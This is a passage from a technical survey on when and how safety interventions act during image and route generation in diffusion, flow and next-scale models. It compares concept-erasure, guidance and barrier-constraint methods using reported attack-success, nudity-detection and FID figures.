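Adaptive control partly solves the problem of choosing a window. The experiments on scene context showed that a feature can settle at different steps in different runs. Unlike a fixed schedule, a monitor can respond to this variation. A detector with a threshold can also leave most harmless runs unchanged.

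Designers still make the rest of the choice through other settings. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, the fade begins at 72% of the run whatever the picture looks like, and the strength factor α can vary only between 0.94 and 1.22 when the method runs on SAFREE. The rules for qualifying depend on the current state, but someone had to choose their thresholds. Han and Lee's method also requires someone to choose the reward weights and the interval between checks. With a check every five steps, 21% of pictures were inappropriate, compared with 34% with a check every six steps. Han and Lee attribute the increase to unsafe content emerging and spreading between checks. But the change removes only one of nine checks, so the increase may partly reflect differences between training runs.

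None of the ablations isolates the timing of a correction:

- In *Decoupled Safety Control*, replacing the last stage of the method with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the ASR on MMA-Diffusion from 0.167 to 0.492, the largest rise among the five stages. That stage sets both the strength of the correction and its release.
- Han and Lee replaced the learned strength with a constant 0.5, which worsened both safety and FID. A constant 0.5 may also change the total amount of correction.
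- Removing the reward at each check raised the share of inappropriate pictures from 19% to 31% on ordinary prompts. This shows that feedback during the run helps training, but Han and Lee did not compare rising weights with equal ones.

A fairer test would record the average strength that an adaptive method uses at each step, then apply those averages as a fixed schedule to every run. If the fixed schedule did as well, the benefit would come from acting in a good window, and operators could use the schedule without a monitor. If it did worse, the difference would measure the value of responding to each run. An even simpler test would change only the 72% release point, to show whether the fade at the end matters.

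## Retraining a model to forget a concept at selected steps

Guidance, detectors and adaptive controls all run alongside the image network, so anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave them out. Concept erasure builds the safeguard into the weights instead, so developers decide during training, rather than during generation, which steps it should affect.

### Erasure at every step

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, developed the first widely used method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. One copy of the model stays frozen while a second copy learns, and each update has three parts:

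1. The learning copy starts from noise with the concept c as its prompt and stops partway, which gives an unfinished latent z.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z twice, with and without the prompt c.
3. The method combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept, and moves the learning copy's prediction towards it.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the training loss in this form:

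```
target  =  ε(z) − η · ( ε(z | c) − ε(z) )
loss    =  ‖ ε_new(z | c) − target ‖²
```

If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one element without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the target is 0.1 at strength η = 1 and −0.1 at η = 3. Ordinary guidance then multiplies the effect. With η = 1 and a guidance weight of 7.5, the prompt "nudity" pushes a fully retrained model away from nudity as strongly as it pushed the original model towards it.

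The unfinished latents come from steps throughout the run, so the model learns the new behaviour at every noise level. Developers can also choose which layers to retrain. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. It suits concepts that users request by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

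On the I2P prompts, ESD-u at η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stronger settings removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects, which Gandikota and colleagues measured with an image classifier:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Fall in classifier accuracy on object images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

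Erasing whole object classes did more harm. Across ten models, each trained to forget one class, the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 78% to 13%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Forgetting French horns cut accuracy on the other classes from 76% to 49%. The model trained to forget churches could still mostly generate them, because it tended to remove the crosses but keep the buildings.

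FID did not reveal this damage. On everyday captions, the model that had forgotten nudity scored 13.7, slightly better than the original's 14.5.

### Why unrelated pictures change

The model uses the same weights for every prompt and noise level, so an update that changes its prediction for "nudity" can also change its prediction for "swimmer" or "French horn". *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for mapping erased concepts to completely unrelated ones and for disrupting the layout and meaning of other pictures. *Erasing More than Intended?* examines damage to concepts that are more or less closely related to the erased one. An average over everyday captions can hide this damage.

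Training at high noise is especially risky because the difference between the predictions with and without "nudity" is very unspecific at that stage. Reversing it trains the model to avoid layouts that are also needed for harmless prompts.

Leaving the early steps out of training reduces the risk of altering the model's predictions at those steps but doesn't remove it. The network receives the noise level as an input, so it can learn to behave differently at different steps, but ESD's loss doesn't require this. Updates made with late latents can still change early predictions unless the developer adds a penalty for such changes.

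### Preserving the early prediction

ANT, a method from 2025, retrains the model to keep its original prediction in the early steps and reverse the direction of guidance in the middle and late steps. ESD's target uses the same reversed direction, so the main difference is that ANT does not apply it while the layout forms. ANT also does not require choosing an anchor, a harmless concept that replaces the erased one. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) describes ANT as complementary to methods that search for a concept's critical steps.

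Like the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion, ANT's delay preserves the layout, which may already include a sexual pose.

In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues (2026) choose the steps separately for each concept, using the image generator as a classifier. A diffusion classifier adds known noise to a picture, has the network predict that noise under several prompts, and picks the prompt with the smallest error. The steps where the prompt changes the error most can indicate when the concept forms, as in the earlier measurements of feature information. Miao and colleagues found that each concept depends on only a narrow set of steps.

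The main loss then aligns the model's prediction for the unwanted concept with its prediction for an anchor, though one version of the loss needs no anchor. Two further losses protect the early prediction and the concepts the model should keep.

Miao and colleagues report that FID fell by 29%, from 9.51 to 6.74, while the method still removed the target concept. These scores aren't comparable with ESD's. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.5 against real photographs in the ESD tests, so the 6.74 was probably measured against the original model's pictures. The improvement also reflects the whole method, including both protective losses, and cannot be credited to step selection alone.

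### A table of key steps

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of step selection in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*. They first restricted ESD to the last 70% of steps, with 70% as many updates, and found that it kept about 95% of its effect on nudity.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), builds a table of steps to train on. For nudity in a 50-step run, the table starts by listing steps 15 to 50 in order, then repeats them. After a set number of rounds it drops step 15, later step 16, and so on, so the last steps receive the most training. They found that the best range depends on the concept: the last 70% of the run for nudity and object classes, the last 50% for styles, and the last 20% for individual people or landmarks.

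The main loss is the same as ESD's with η = 1, except that it omits the square. A much weaker term moves the prediction without a prompt away from the concept. This shift grows from zero at the start of the run to 0.5% of the difference between the two predictions at the end. The training prompts include shuffled and misspelled variants, and the method adds noise to their encoded form.

To see which steps matter, the researchers changed the starting point of the table:

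| Method and steps retrained (of 50) | Nudity removed | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all steps | 88.2% | 39.3% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| KSCU, all steps | 96.0% | 26.7% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| KSCU, from step 10 | 96.1% | 23.0% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| KSCU, from step 15 | 96.5% | 23.2% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| KSCU, from step 20 | 79.7% | 59.2% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

(P4D, like UnlearnDiff, is a method for producing adversarial prompts. "Nudity removed" is the fall in the number of exposed regions that NudeNet finds, from 575 without erasure.)

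Leaving the first 10 steps out of retraining improved FID by 4.5 points without reducing safety. This is good evidence that retraining the early steps damages harmless pictures, at least with this loss. But ESD also trains on all steps and had an FID of 15.4, so part of KSCU's gain from skipping early steps only offsets damage from its other changes.

Leaving out steps 15 to 19 as well made the model much less safe, raising the number of exposed regions from about 20 to about 117. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, those steps cover noise levels from about 3.3 down to 2.3, which is where the latest of the delayed text safeguards switch on. The large effect is surprising because these steps get the fewest updates in the table. If the table dropped one step after every round, steps 15 to 19 would account for only 15 of the 750 updates. Several training runs per setting would make the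 result more convincing.

KSCU's gains over ESD are smaller for other concepts. KSCU removed object classes from 70.0% of pictures and ESD from 68.6%, and they scored almost equally on the classes to be kept. Both removed styles completely, but KSCU preserved other styles slightly better (88.7% against 85.7%). EDiff, another erasure method, removed classes from 78% of pictures but had a worse FID than KSCU (48 against 26).

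The results for individual landmarks suggest that late training can spread to earlier steps. After erasure, the Eiffel Tower became a highway. If the training covered only the last 20% of the run, as the analysis of key steps recommends, the model's early predictions must have changed too, because the last 10 steps cannot turn a tower into a road. (The paper's training details instead give step 15 as the starting point for everything except styles, which would explain the change more simply.)

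### Steering the first half

*TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first weakens the prompt's influence on all steps, then retrains the early ones in a second stage.

The first edits the cross-attention weights that process the encoded prompt. The text encoder ends every prompt with a special marker whose encoded form summarises the whole text. Chen and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for sexual content and matched each with a safe counterpart, such as "a person wearing clothes". They then solved a least-squares problem to give each unsafe prompt's marker the same effect as its safe counterpart's. The network uses these weights at every step, so the edit applies throughout the run rather than at selected steps.

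The second stage retrains the layers that process the picture, using latents from steps 0 to 25 of 50-step runs. For each latent, the frozen original model supplies a safe prediction and an unsafe one, both strengthened by guidance with a weight of 15. The loss is

```
loss  =  max( ‖ε_new − ε_safe‖² − ‖ε_new − ε_unsafe‖² + 0.01 ,  0 )
```

so training continues until the prediction is closer to the safe target than to the unsafe one by a set margin. A second term, with a weight of 100, keeps the prediction without a prompt unchanged at all noise levels.

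Chen and colleagues tested each stage separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their I2P column covers the 931 prompts tagged as sexual, and their FID compares pictures with those of the original model:

| Stages applied | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 59.5% | 57.8% | 79.0% | – |
| Text edit | 5.1% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 11.9 |
| Early steering | 13.9% | 26.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 11.0 |
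| Both | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.1 |

Early steering works poorly alone. Chen and colleagues explain that the prompt still leads later steps to restore the sexual content. After the text edit had removed most of the prompt's influence, adding early steering cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of adversarial prompts from 9.8% to 1.3% and raised FID by only 0.14. Strengthening the text edit instead cut the ASR only to 4.9% and raised FID by 1.9.

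The preservation term accounts for much of the low damage. Without it, the ASR fell further, to 0.3%, but FID rose to 14.6. The choice of the first half of the steps has less support. Chen and colleagues chose it from experience, because outlines form before a turning point in the middle of the run. Their ablations vary the losses, the guidance weight and the training prompts, but not the steps.

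### Why the methods choose different steps

| Method | Steps that learn the new behaviour | Protection for early predictions | What replaces the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All | None | Nothing specified |
| ANT | Middle and late | Yes | Nothing specified |
| SDErasure | A few, chosen for each concept | Yes | An anchor, or nothing specified |
| KSCU | Last 70% for nudity | None with the concept as prompt | Nothing specified |
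| TRCE | All for the text edit, first half for steering | Only without a prompt | A safe counterpart |

The type of concept explains some of the variation in which steps the methods target. KSCU uses different ranges of steps for nudity, styles and individuals, and SDErasure selects steps for each concept. But KSCU and TRCE target different steps for nudity, even in the same model.

The choice of anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one, doesn't explain that disagreement either. *SPARE* (2026) trains only on the steps where the runs for the original concept and its anchor diverge, and finds that these steps depend heavily on the concept. A nude person and a clothed one can share a scene and a pose, so their runs should diverge fairly late. TRCE, which uses a clothed person as its anchor, should therefore act later than a method with no anchor, but it acts earlier.

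Differences in measurement make the methods look further apart than they are. ESD's developers reported an 83% reduction in nude images, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, ESD lowered the share of unsafe images on I2P only from 34.7% to 31.2%. Chen and colleagues may have used the cross-attention variant, which ESD's developers found less effective for nudity. FID is also measured against real photographs for KSCU but against the original model's output for TRCE. Neither difference would reverse the order of two settings within one paper.

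A better explanation is that early and later steps have different effects. If the prompt still steers the model towards nudity, that influence has to be countered even after the layout has formed, which is why KSCU needs the later steps and early steering alone fails. If another edit has already weakened the prompt's influence, a small early change can steer generation towards a safe image, and the later steps won't reverse it. Timing may not be the only reason TRCE's early stage gave weak results on its own, because its training was also gentler than KSCU's, with a learning rate one tenth as high and a strong preservation term.

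The "early" and "late" ranges also overlap: TRCE steers steps 0 to 25 and KSCU trains on steps 15 to 50, so both cover steps 15 to 25. KSCU lost most of its advantage when it skipped the first five of these steps. Both results would make sense if nudity depended mainly on steps 15 to 25. Researchers could test this by keeping TRCE's text edit fixed and moving its second stage from steps 0–15 to 10–25 and then to 25–50.

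*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) suggests that the prompt also matters. When a face-generating model was retrained, without prompts, to forget particular pictures, the training signal changed most in the middle steps. For pictures memorised together with a prompt, the paper instead suggests controlling the run early, before its outcome is settled. This agrees with the earlier finding that delayed guidance can prevent copying.

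### When generation differs from training

A model retrained to change its behaviour only at selected noise levels is unprotected at the others. The training latents can also cover a narrower range of settings than people use to generate images. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, trained ESD on latents from 50-step runs of one deterministic sampler with a guidance weight of 3, whereas the original ESD tests generated images with a weight of 7.5.

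Changing the number of steps seems to do little harm to the erasure, because the network responds to the noise level, not the step's number. *TRCE* used 50-step runs for training and 30-step runs for its main tests, and the concepts stayed erased. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) retrained a fast generator for one-step use and found that it still forgot the target concepts in runs of up to 30 steps. The paper concludes that retraining a few early steps can be enough. This is encouraging for early erasure, but the evidence consists of example pictures of specific concepts.

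The starting point could matter more, because image-editing programs often begin from a partly noised picture and so skip the highest noise levels. Erasure that works only at those levels would then have no effect, while erasure in the later steps could still work. The robustness tests of KSCU and TRCE don't cover this case, because they vary the prompt and always start from pure noise.

Even the prompt tests differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used the attack methods to construct adversarial prompts, and 47% of the UnlearnDiff attacks still succeeded against KSCU. *TRCE* used published lists of prompts, which nobody had optimised against the retrained model, so its 0.7% on UnlearnDiff probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. *VisualErase* argues that robust erasure has to remove the ways the model can form the unwanted image, not just the words that trigger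 it. An operator who retrains selected steps should therefore repeat the safety tests with every sampler and starting point the product offers.

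## Generators with very few steps or explicit resolution levels

Many current image generators finish in one to eight steps, so a safeguard can be switched on or off at only a few points. In a flow model that takes four equal steps, the first step goes from pure noise to a noise-to-image ratio σ/α of 3. The second brings the ratio down to 1, the third to 0.33, and the fourth gives the finished latent. "The first 20% of the schedule" is then less than one step, so an operator has to apply the safeguard to the whole first step or leave it out. In DINOv2 features, class and outline took shape fastest at 13% and 20% of a flow run, respectively. Both points fall within the first step, so no active window could include one without the other.

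Developers usually make few-step generators by distillation. A copy of a many-step model (the student) learns to reproduce in one long step what the original (the teacher) does in many short ones. A one-step student goes straight from noise to a finished picture, so a monitor has no unfinished output to check.

### Fewer steps, more unsafe pictures

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, compared distilled student models with their teachers on 1,000 explicit prompts, with five pictures per prompt. NudeNet flagged 24.3% of pictures from the 28-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% from its four-step student, Turbo. They also distilled the 50-step FLUX.1-dev with a lighter method called SCFM, and the rate rose from 25.6% to 32.8%. The rate for the four-step FLUX Schnell was only 23.5%, but its developers have not disclosed its teacher, so nobody can tell whether distillation made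 it less safe.

Distillation changes the weights as well as the number of steps. To isolate the steps, Ziv and Sharif ran the full-length models with only 16:

| Model | Usual steps | Flagged by NudeNet, usual steps | Flagged, 16 steps | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 24.9% | 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 25.6% | 28.1% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, erased with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 8.6% | 5% |
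| FLUX.1-dev, erased with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 23% |

The reported average rise of about 10% is relative, and amounts to 1.3 percentage points in absolute terms. With 5,000 pictures per setting, the two Stable Diffusion increases are small enough to be chance, while the FLUX increases are probably real. FLUX also had the larger cut in steps. The model with a defence lost proportionally more safety than the one without, so the result of a safety test at 50 steps may not hold for a user who chooses 16 to save time.

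Still, these increases are much smaller than the seven-to-eight-point gaps between teachers and students. Distillation therefore seems to account for most of the lost safety, although the students also take far fewer than 16 steps.

### Why erasure weakens in students

Erasure also works less well on most students. The table gives the share of flagged pictures that each method eliminated, calculated from Ziv and Sharif's rates:

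| Erasure method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Turbo (student) | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66% | 53% | 78% | 74% |
| EraseAnything | 39% | 7% | 68% | 50% |
| UCE | 24% | 30% | 18% | 15% |

ESD and EraseAnything retrain the model on unfinished latents, and both lose effect on student models. UCE, which directly edits the layers that bring the prompt into the network, is the weakest method but works about as well on students as on teachers. This suggests that the retraining causes the loss.

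Ziv and Sharif found two likely causes. First, heavily distilled students are more sensitive than their teachers to small changes in the latent or the weights. After such a change, Turbo's prediction moved about twice as far as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's moved four to five times as far as FLUX.1-dev's. The students were most sensitive at high noise. FLUX SCFM was hardly more sensitive than its teacher, and ESD worked almost as well on it as on the teacher.

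Second, ESD has a poor direction to reverse in heavily distilled students. That direction is the difference between the prediction for "nudity" and the prediction without a prompt. These students have learned to imitate guided predictions, so their prediction for "nudity" already includes guidance, while distillation never directly trains the prediction without a prompt. The difference is therefore too large and points in a different direction from the teacher's. For Turbo, its cosine similarity to the teacher's direction was only 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

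The proposed remedy, DICE, changes where the training latents come from. ESD takes them from the model's own runs, so for a one-step student they are always pure noise. DICE has the frozen student generate a finished picture, then mixes it with noise at a level drawn uniformly from the whole range. It also penalises departures from the frozen student's predictions and suppresses attention to the unwanted word.

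NudeNet's detection rate fell to 3.2% on Turbo, 4.6% on FLUX Schnell and 5.3% on FLUX SCFM, with small losses in HPSv2, a learned score of picture quality. When Ziv and Sharif went back to latents from Turbo's own runs, the rate fell slightly further, to 2.7%, but HPSv2 dropped from 0.283 to 0.265. As with KSCU, heavy training at high noise seems to damage pictures.

The erasure is less complete than NudeNet's figures suggest. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker still flagged 43% of Turbo's pictures after DICE. Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded on 12% to 32% of prompts, depending on the model, and UnlearnDiff attacks on 27% to 50%.

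### Editing the velocity

Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, argue that ordinary guidance relies on many small pushes, so with few steps it is either too weak or strong enough to spoil the picture. Their method, VESFlow, needs no retraining. It uses a detector g, which estimates the probability that the predicted clean sample D is unsafe, and changes the flow model's velocity v:

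```
D   =  z − t · v
Δv  =  t/(1 − t) · ∇g(D) / (1 − g(D))
v   ←  v + λ · Δv
```

Here t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0, and λ sets the strength. The push grows with the detector's confidence that the content is unsafe and nearly vanishes when D clearly indicates safe content. The factor t/(1 − t) is the noise-to-image ratio, so the timing depends on the noise level rather than the step number. This factor would be infinite at the first step, so the method caps it.

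The sampler multiplies the velocity by the step length, so longer steps make up for using fewer of them. A correction to D has the same advantage in the basic loop described earlier. Any gain over Safety-Guided Flow may therefore come mainly from the detector, which responds to the current picture instead of stored ones.

VESFlow's strong early push is partly a product of an approximation, so its schedule isn't independent evidence for acting early, though Choi and Yoon say the push agrees with earlier findings in favour of doing so. The exact formula uses the gradient with respect to the noisy state z, which they replace with the gradient with respect to D. D barely responds to z at high noise, so this replacement makes the early push too large. In the toy case with a safe image at −1 and an unsafe one at +1, the prediction for z = 0 should always move by −1. With λ = 1 and an ideal detector,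 VESFlow's formula moves it by −9.1 when σ/α is 10 and by −0.5 when σ/α is 1. The method may still work well in practice.

When VESFlow protected a four-step version of FLUX, 15.2% of Ring-A-Bell attacks and 7.5% of MMA-Diffusion attacks still succeeded. A stronger variant described on the project page (*VESFlow*, Choi and Yoon, 2026) also pushes away from the unsafe velocity and reduces the rates to 6.3% and 6.8%. To protect harmless requests and save computation, both variants act only on prompts whose CLIP encoding is close to a list of unsafe words, so they do nothing against an attack that gets past this filter.

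### Cancelling a concept inside attention

Ordinary negative prompts fail in these models for a related reason, which is that most distilled students run without classifier-free guidance, and adding it distorts the picture. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) shows a winter landscape generated in four steps with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake remains, and the trees are oversaturated.

Their method, value sign flip, puts both prompts into the same attention calculation. In attention, each image region has a query Q, which the network compares with a key K for every word. The region then receives an average of the words' values V, weighted by how well they match. The method reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

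```
Z = softmax( Q · [K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ / √d ) · [V⁺, −α·V⁻]
```

The keys are unchanged, so cancellation is strongest in the regions that most resemble the unwanted object. Because this happens in every layer of every step, the method needs no active window. Ban and colleagues found that ordinary negative prompts act with a delay. One cause is that the network makes its two predictions separately, which this method avoids.

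Guo and Du tested 200 deliberately difficult pairs, such as a bicycle without wheels. A vision-language model judged whether the unwanted element was absent:

| Method | Unwanted element absent | Picture matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99% |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 30% | 100% |
| NASA, an earlier attention method | 38% | 97% |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 42% | 98% |
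| Value sign flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87% |

With only a few steps, value sign flip does better than a 28-step run with an ordinary negative prompt. But even the strong setting fails nearly half the time, and the test includes no nudity or violence. Removing nudity may be easier than removing a bicycle's wheels, but that would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

### Generating one resolution at a time

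Next-scale image models also take few steps, but each step has a fixed resolution. The model first predicts a 1 × 1 grid, then a 2 × 2 grid, and so on. If r₁ to r_K are the grids, the probability of a picture is

```
p(r₁, …, r_K | prompt)  =  p(r₁ | prompt) · p(r₂ | r₁, prompt) · …
                           · p(r_K | r₁, …, r_(K−1), prompt)
```

A next-scale model predicts all cells of a grid at once. Each grid holds only what the coarser ones lack, and the program enlarges all the grids to full size and adds them up. *Multi-scale Autoregressive Models are Laplacian, Discrete, and Latent Diffusion Models in Disguise* (Hong and Belkadi, 2025) compares the grids to the differences between levels in an image pyramid (a Laplacian pyramid) and treats both next-scale and diffusion models as ways of refining a picture step by step. The main difference for a safeguard is that a diffusion step can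 revise the whole latent, whereas a next-scale model never resamples a finished grid and can only add later grids to it.

*Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) introduced S-VARE, an early erasure method for these models. S-VARE retrains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, and it treats all scales alike. Three methods from 2026 target only some scales, but they differ in which ones.

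In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrain the model only at the 1 × 1 grid. They argue that the prompt's meaning is fixed there because that single cell affects every position in the picture. They measured attention to the word "nude" and found a large value at the first scale, almost none at the next three and very little later. But their measure counts only increases over the previous scale, so it would also read zero after the first scale if attention stayed equally high throughout. They also say that training at one scale leaves finer textures untouched, but this doesn't follow, because the same network generates every scale.

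ScaleErasure guides the model during generation at scales 3 to 8 of 13, leaving out the two coarsest. A cell in a 2 × 2 grid covers a quarter of the picture and mixes a figure with its background, so the method cannot find the unsafe part at that scale. From scale 3 on, it selects the cells and individual output bits most closely linked to the unsafe concept and replaces their guidance with a push from that concept towards a safe one. This adds 9% to generation time when guidance stops after scale 8, compared with 35% when it continues to the last scale. *ScaleErasure* reports that guiding the later scales adds little safety.

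LoCo chooses network layers, scales and grid positions together. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank all combinations of the three by how much the concept's words contribute through attention, then restrict retraining to the top 5%. They found 94.7% of the targeted signal in the first two scales, which ScaleErasure avoids.

| Method | Scales changed | Exposed parts found, before and after | FID, before and after |
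|---|---|---|---|
| S-VARE, tested by Jiang and colleagues | All | 211 → 82 | 29.3 → 30.1 |
| LoCo | Selected positions, mostly in the first two | 211 → 75 | 29.3 → 29.9 |
| SACE | First | 811 → 446 | 25.3 → 23.5 |
| ScaleErasure | 3 to 8 | 1,042 → 182 | 2.9 after, apparently against the original model's pictures |

(SACE's text gives its FID as 26.0 instead of 23.5. For female breasts and genitalia of either sex plus male breasts, its count fell from 282 to 71.)

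Only the first two rows come from the same tests. S-VARE looks much worse in Yang and colleagues' reimplementation, where people still saw nudity in 81% of its pictures, compared with 17.5% for SACE. SACE was less effective on objects. When it was used to erase churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 65% of the relevant pictures, down from 97%.

The methods may act at different scales because they intervene in different ways. Retraining can change how the network responds to a word, and that response may carry over to later scales. ScaleErasure changes the output directly, so at the 1 × 1 grid it would change the whole picture. When *ScaleErasure* removed the selection of cells to test how much location matters, the attack success rate fell from 10% to 3.7%, but FID rose from 2.9 to 73.

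### Step number, noise level or spatial scale

Step number is a poor basis for a timing rule because the same step can correspond to different noise levels in runs of different lengths. Noise level carries over better between such runs. In a one-dimensional example, Choi and Yoon show that the exact safe velocity leads runs to the safe region with either 20 steps or 2. But in ordinary diffusion models, finer detail emerges as the noise falls, so a window that works at high noise may work because of the coarse detail available there.

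Next-scale models work from coarse to fine without diffusion noise, and the unsafe concept still appears early. In *ScaleErasure*, a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe outputs best at the coarse scales. Detectors for diffusion models mostly improve later in the run, but they use the whole unfinished picture, while this classifier uses only what one scale adds.

However, scale alone is not enough to target a safeguard, and where in the network and picture to act made more difference in tests by Jiang and colleagues. When they selected what to retrain by scale only, NudeNet still detected 159 exposed body parts and FID rose to 48.2. Selecting by layer only gave 96 parts and an FID of 33.2, and using layer, scale and position together gave 75 parts and an FID of 29.9.

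A direct test would vary noise and resolution separately. Researchers could do this with the method of Xiao and colleagues, which runs the early diffusion steps at low resolution. They could keep a safeguard at the same noise levels and move only the point where the resolution rises. They could also use the generator from *Frequency Autoregressive Image Generation with Continuous Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which adds higher frequencies over ten steps but keeps the grid at full size. A safeguard could then act on coarse content without being limited to one or four cells.

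## Hard constraints on planned movements

Diffusion and flow models also plan movements for robots and vehicles. They learn from recorded or computed movements and turn noise into a whole route at once. A route is a list of positions (waypoints) for the machine to pass through in order. In a maze that several research groups use as a test, a route has 384 waypoints. Many systems carry out only the first part of a route, then generate a new one from the position they have reached.

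Unlike nudity, a collision can be defined geometrically, so a program can check a finished route for collisions exactly. The same check reveals very little about a noisy draft. If an obstacle covers 2% of the maze and the waypoints start at random positions, the chance that all 384 miss it is about 0.04%. Almost every draft therefore fails the check at first, including those that would have become safe routes.

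### The barrier condition

Safe route planners use the same kind of barrier function h as Safety-Guided Flow, negative only for unsafe states. Suppose the state x moves with velocity f(x) + u, where f comes from the model and u is the safeguard's correction. The state stays safe if

```
∇h(x) · (f(x) + u)  ≥  −α · h(x)          with α > 0
```

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from an obstacle, but not at all at the edge, where h = 0, so a state that starts safe stays safe. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state must have some correction u that meets the condition. For steps of finite length Δ, the corresponding rule is h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔ) · h(now), with αΔ at most 1.

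Safeguards usually apply the smallest correction that works. With one constraint, the solution is

```
c  =  ∇h · f + α·h
u  =  0                        if c ≥ 0
u  =  −c · ∇h / ‖∇h‖²          if c < 0
```

Unlike Safety-Guided Flow, a route planner that knows the obstacle's shape can calculate which direction leads to safety.

For example, a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0) has h = x² + y² − 1. A waypoint at (0, 1.1), just above the obstacle, has h = 0.21 and ∇h = (0, 2.2). If the model moves it with velocity (0.5, −1) and α = 1, then c = −2.2 + 0.21 = −1.99. The correction is u = (0, 0.90), which makes the velocity (0.5, −0.10). This leaves the sideways movement unchanged and almost stops the movement towards the obstacle.

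This velocity describes how the waypoint shifts during denoising. The robot itself has not moved yet.

### Enforcing the constraint at every step

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the barrier condition to each waypoint at every denoising step. In maze tests, the deepest violation fell from 0.98 (almost the centre of an obstacle) to rounding error. The average task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, though scores varied widely between runs.

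The guarantee is weaker for waypoints that start inside an obstacle, and some nearly always do. With the usual linear rule, the condition only makes such a waypoint move toward the obstacle's edge more and more slowly. The proof relies on the sampler's random noise to carry the waypoint across, so it guarantees safety only with a probability close to 1.

Early enforcement can also leave a waypoint stuck. In the example above, suppose the model pulls the waypoint straight down, towards a place on the far side of the obstacle. The correction cancels nearly all of this movement, and the waypoint settles against the obstacle's top edge. Its neighbours may slide round the obstacle, leaving a gap in the route. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) calls this a local trap and counts one whenever two consecutive waypoints are farther apart than a set distance.

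SafeDiffuser has two variants that reduce the problem. One lets waypoints break the condition for a penalty, then stops allowing this towards the end. The other starts with a threshold low enough for the noisy draft to pass and raises it to zero during the run.

### Drafting first and correcting afterwards

SafeFlowMatcher leaves the draft alone until it is a complete route. A flow model first produces the route, usually in a single step, without any constraint. A second phase then applies the barrier condition while the model continues to refine the route with a velocity that fades to zero:

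```
velocity in the second phase  =  a · (1 − t) · v(route, t)  +  correction
```

Here, t rises from 0 to 1 during the second phase, v is the model's velocity, and a is a constant. Without the fading factor, parts of the route became distorted near the end.

Yang and colleagues ran each method 100 times in a maze with two obstacles. In the table, a margin of 0 is the edge of an obstacle and −1 is its centre. Lower acceleration means a smoother route.

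| Method | Smallest margin | Runs with a trap | Score | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, no constraint | −0.825 | 0% | 1.57 | 87 |
| SafeDiffuser, every step | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 | 423 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed early | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 | 398 |
| SafeDiffuser, rising threshold | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 | 125 |
| Flow model, every step | 0.010 | 100% | 1.14 | 13,170 |
| Flow model, relaxed early | 0.010 | 12% | 1.40 | 6,725 |
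| SafeFlowMatcher, no relaxation | 0.010 | 2% | 1.62 | 108 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 | 92 |

Traps become rarer as the constraint is loosened early on, and almost disappear when it applies only to a complete draft. Traps occurred in 100% of runs with the flow model constrained at every step, but in 2% with SafeFlowMatcher without relaxation. This comparison is especially useful because both use the same trained network and neither relaxes the constraint.

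The scores are weaker evidence for late correction. With all constraints off, the two-phase procedure scored 1.63 and the ordinary flow model scored 1.42, so the second phase improves routes even when it has no collisions to correct. SafeDiffuser had a trap in every run and still scored 1.44, so a trap doesn't always prevent success.

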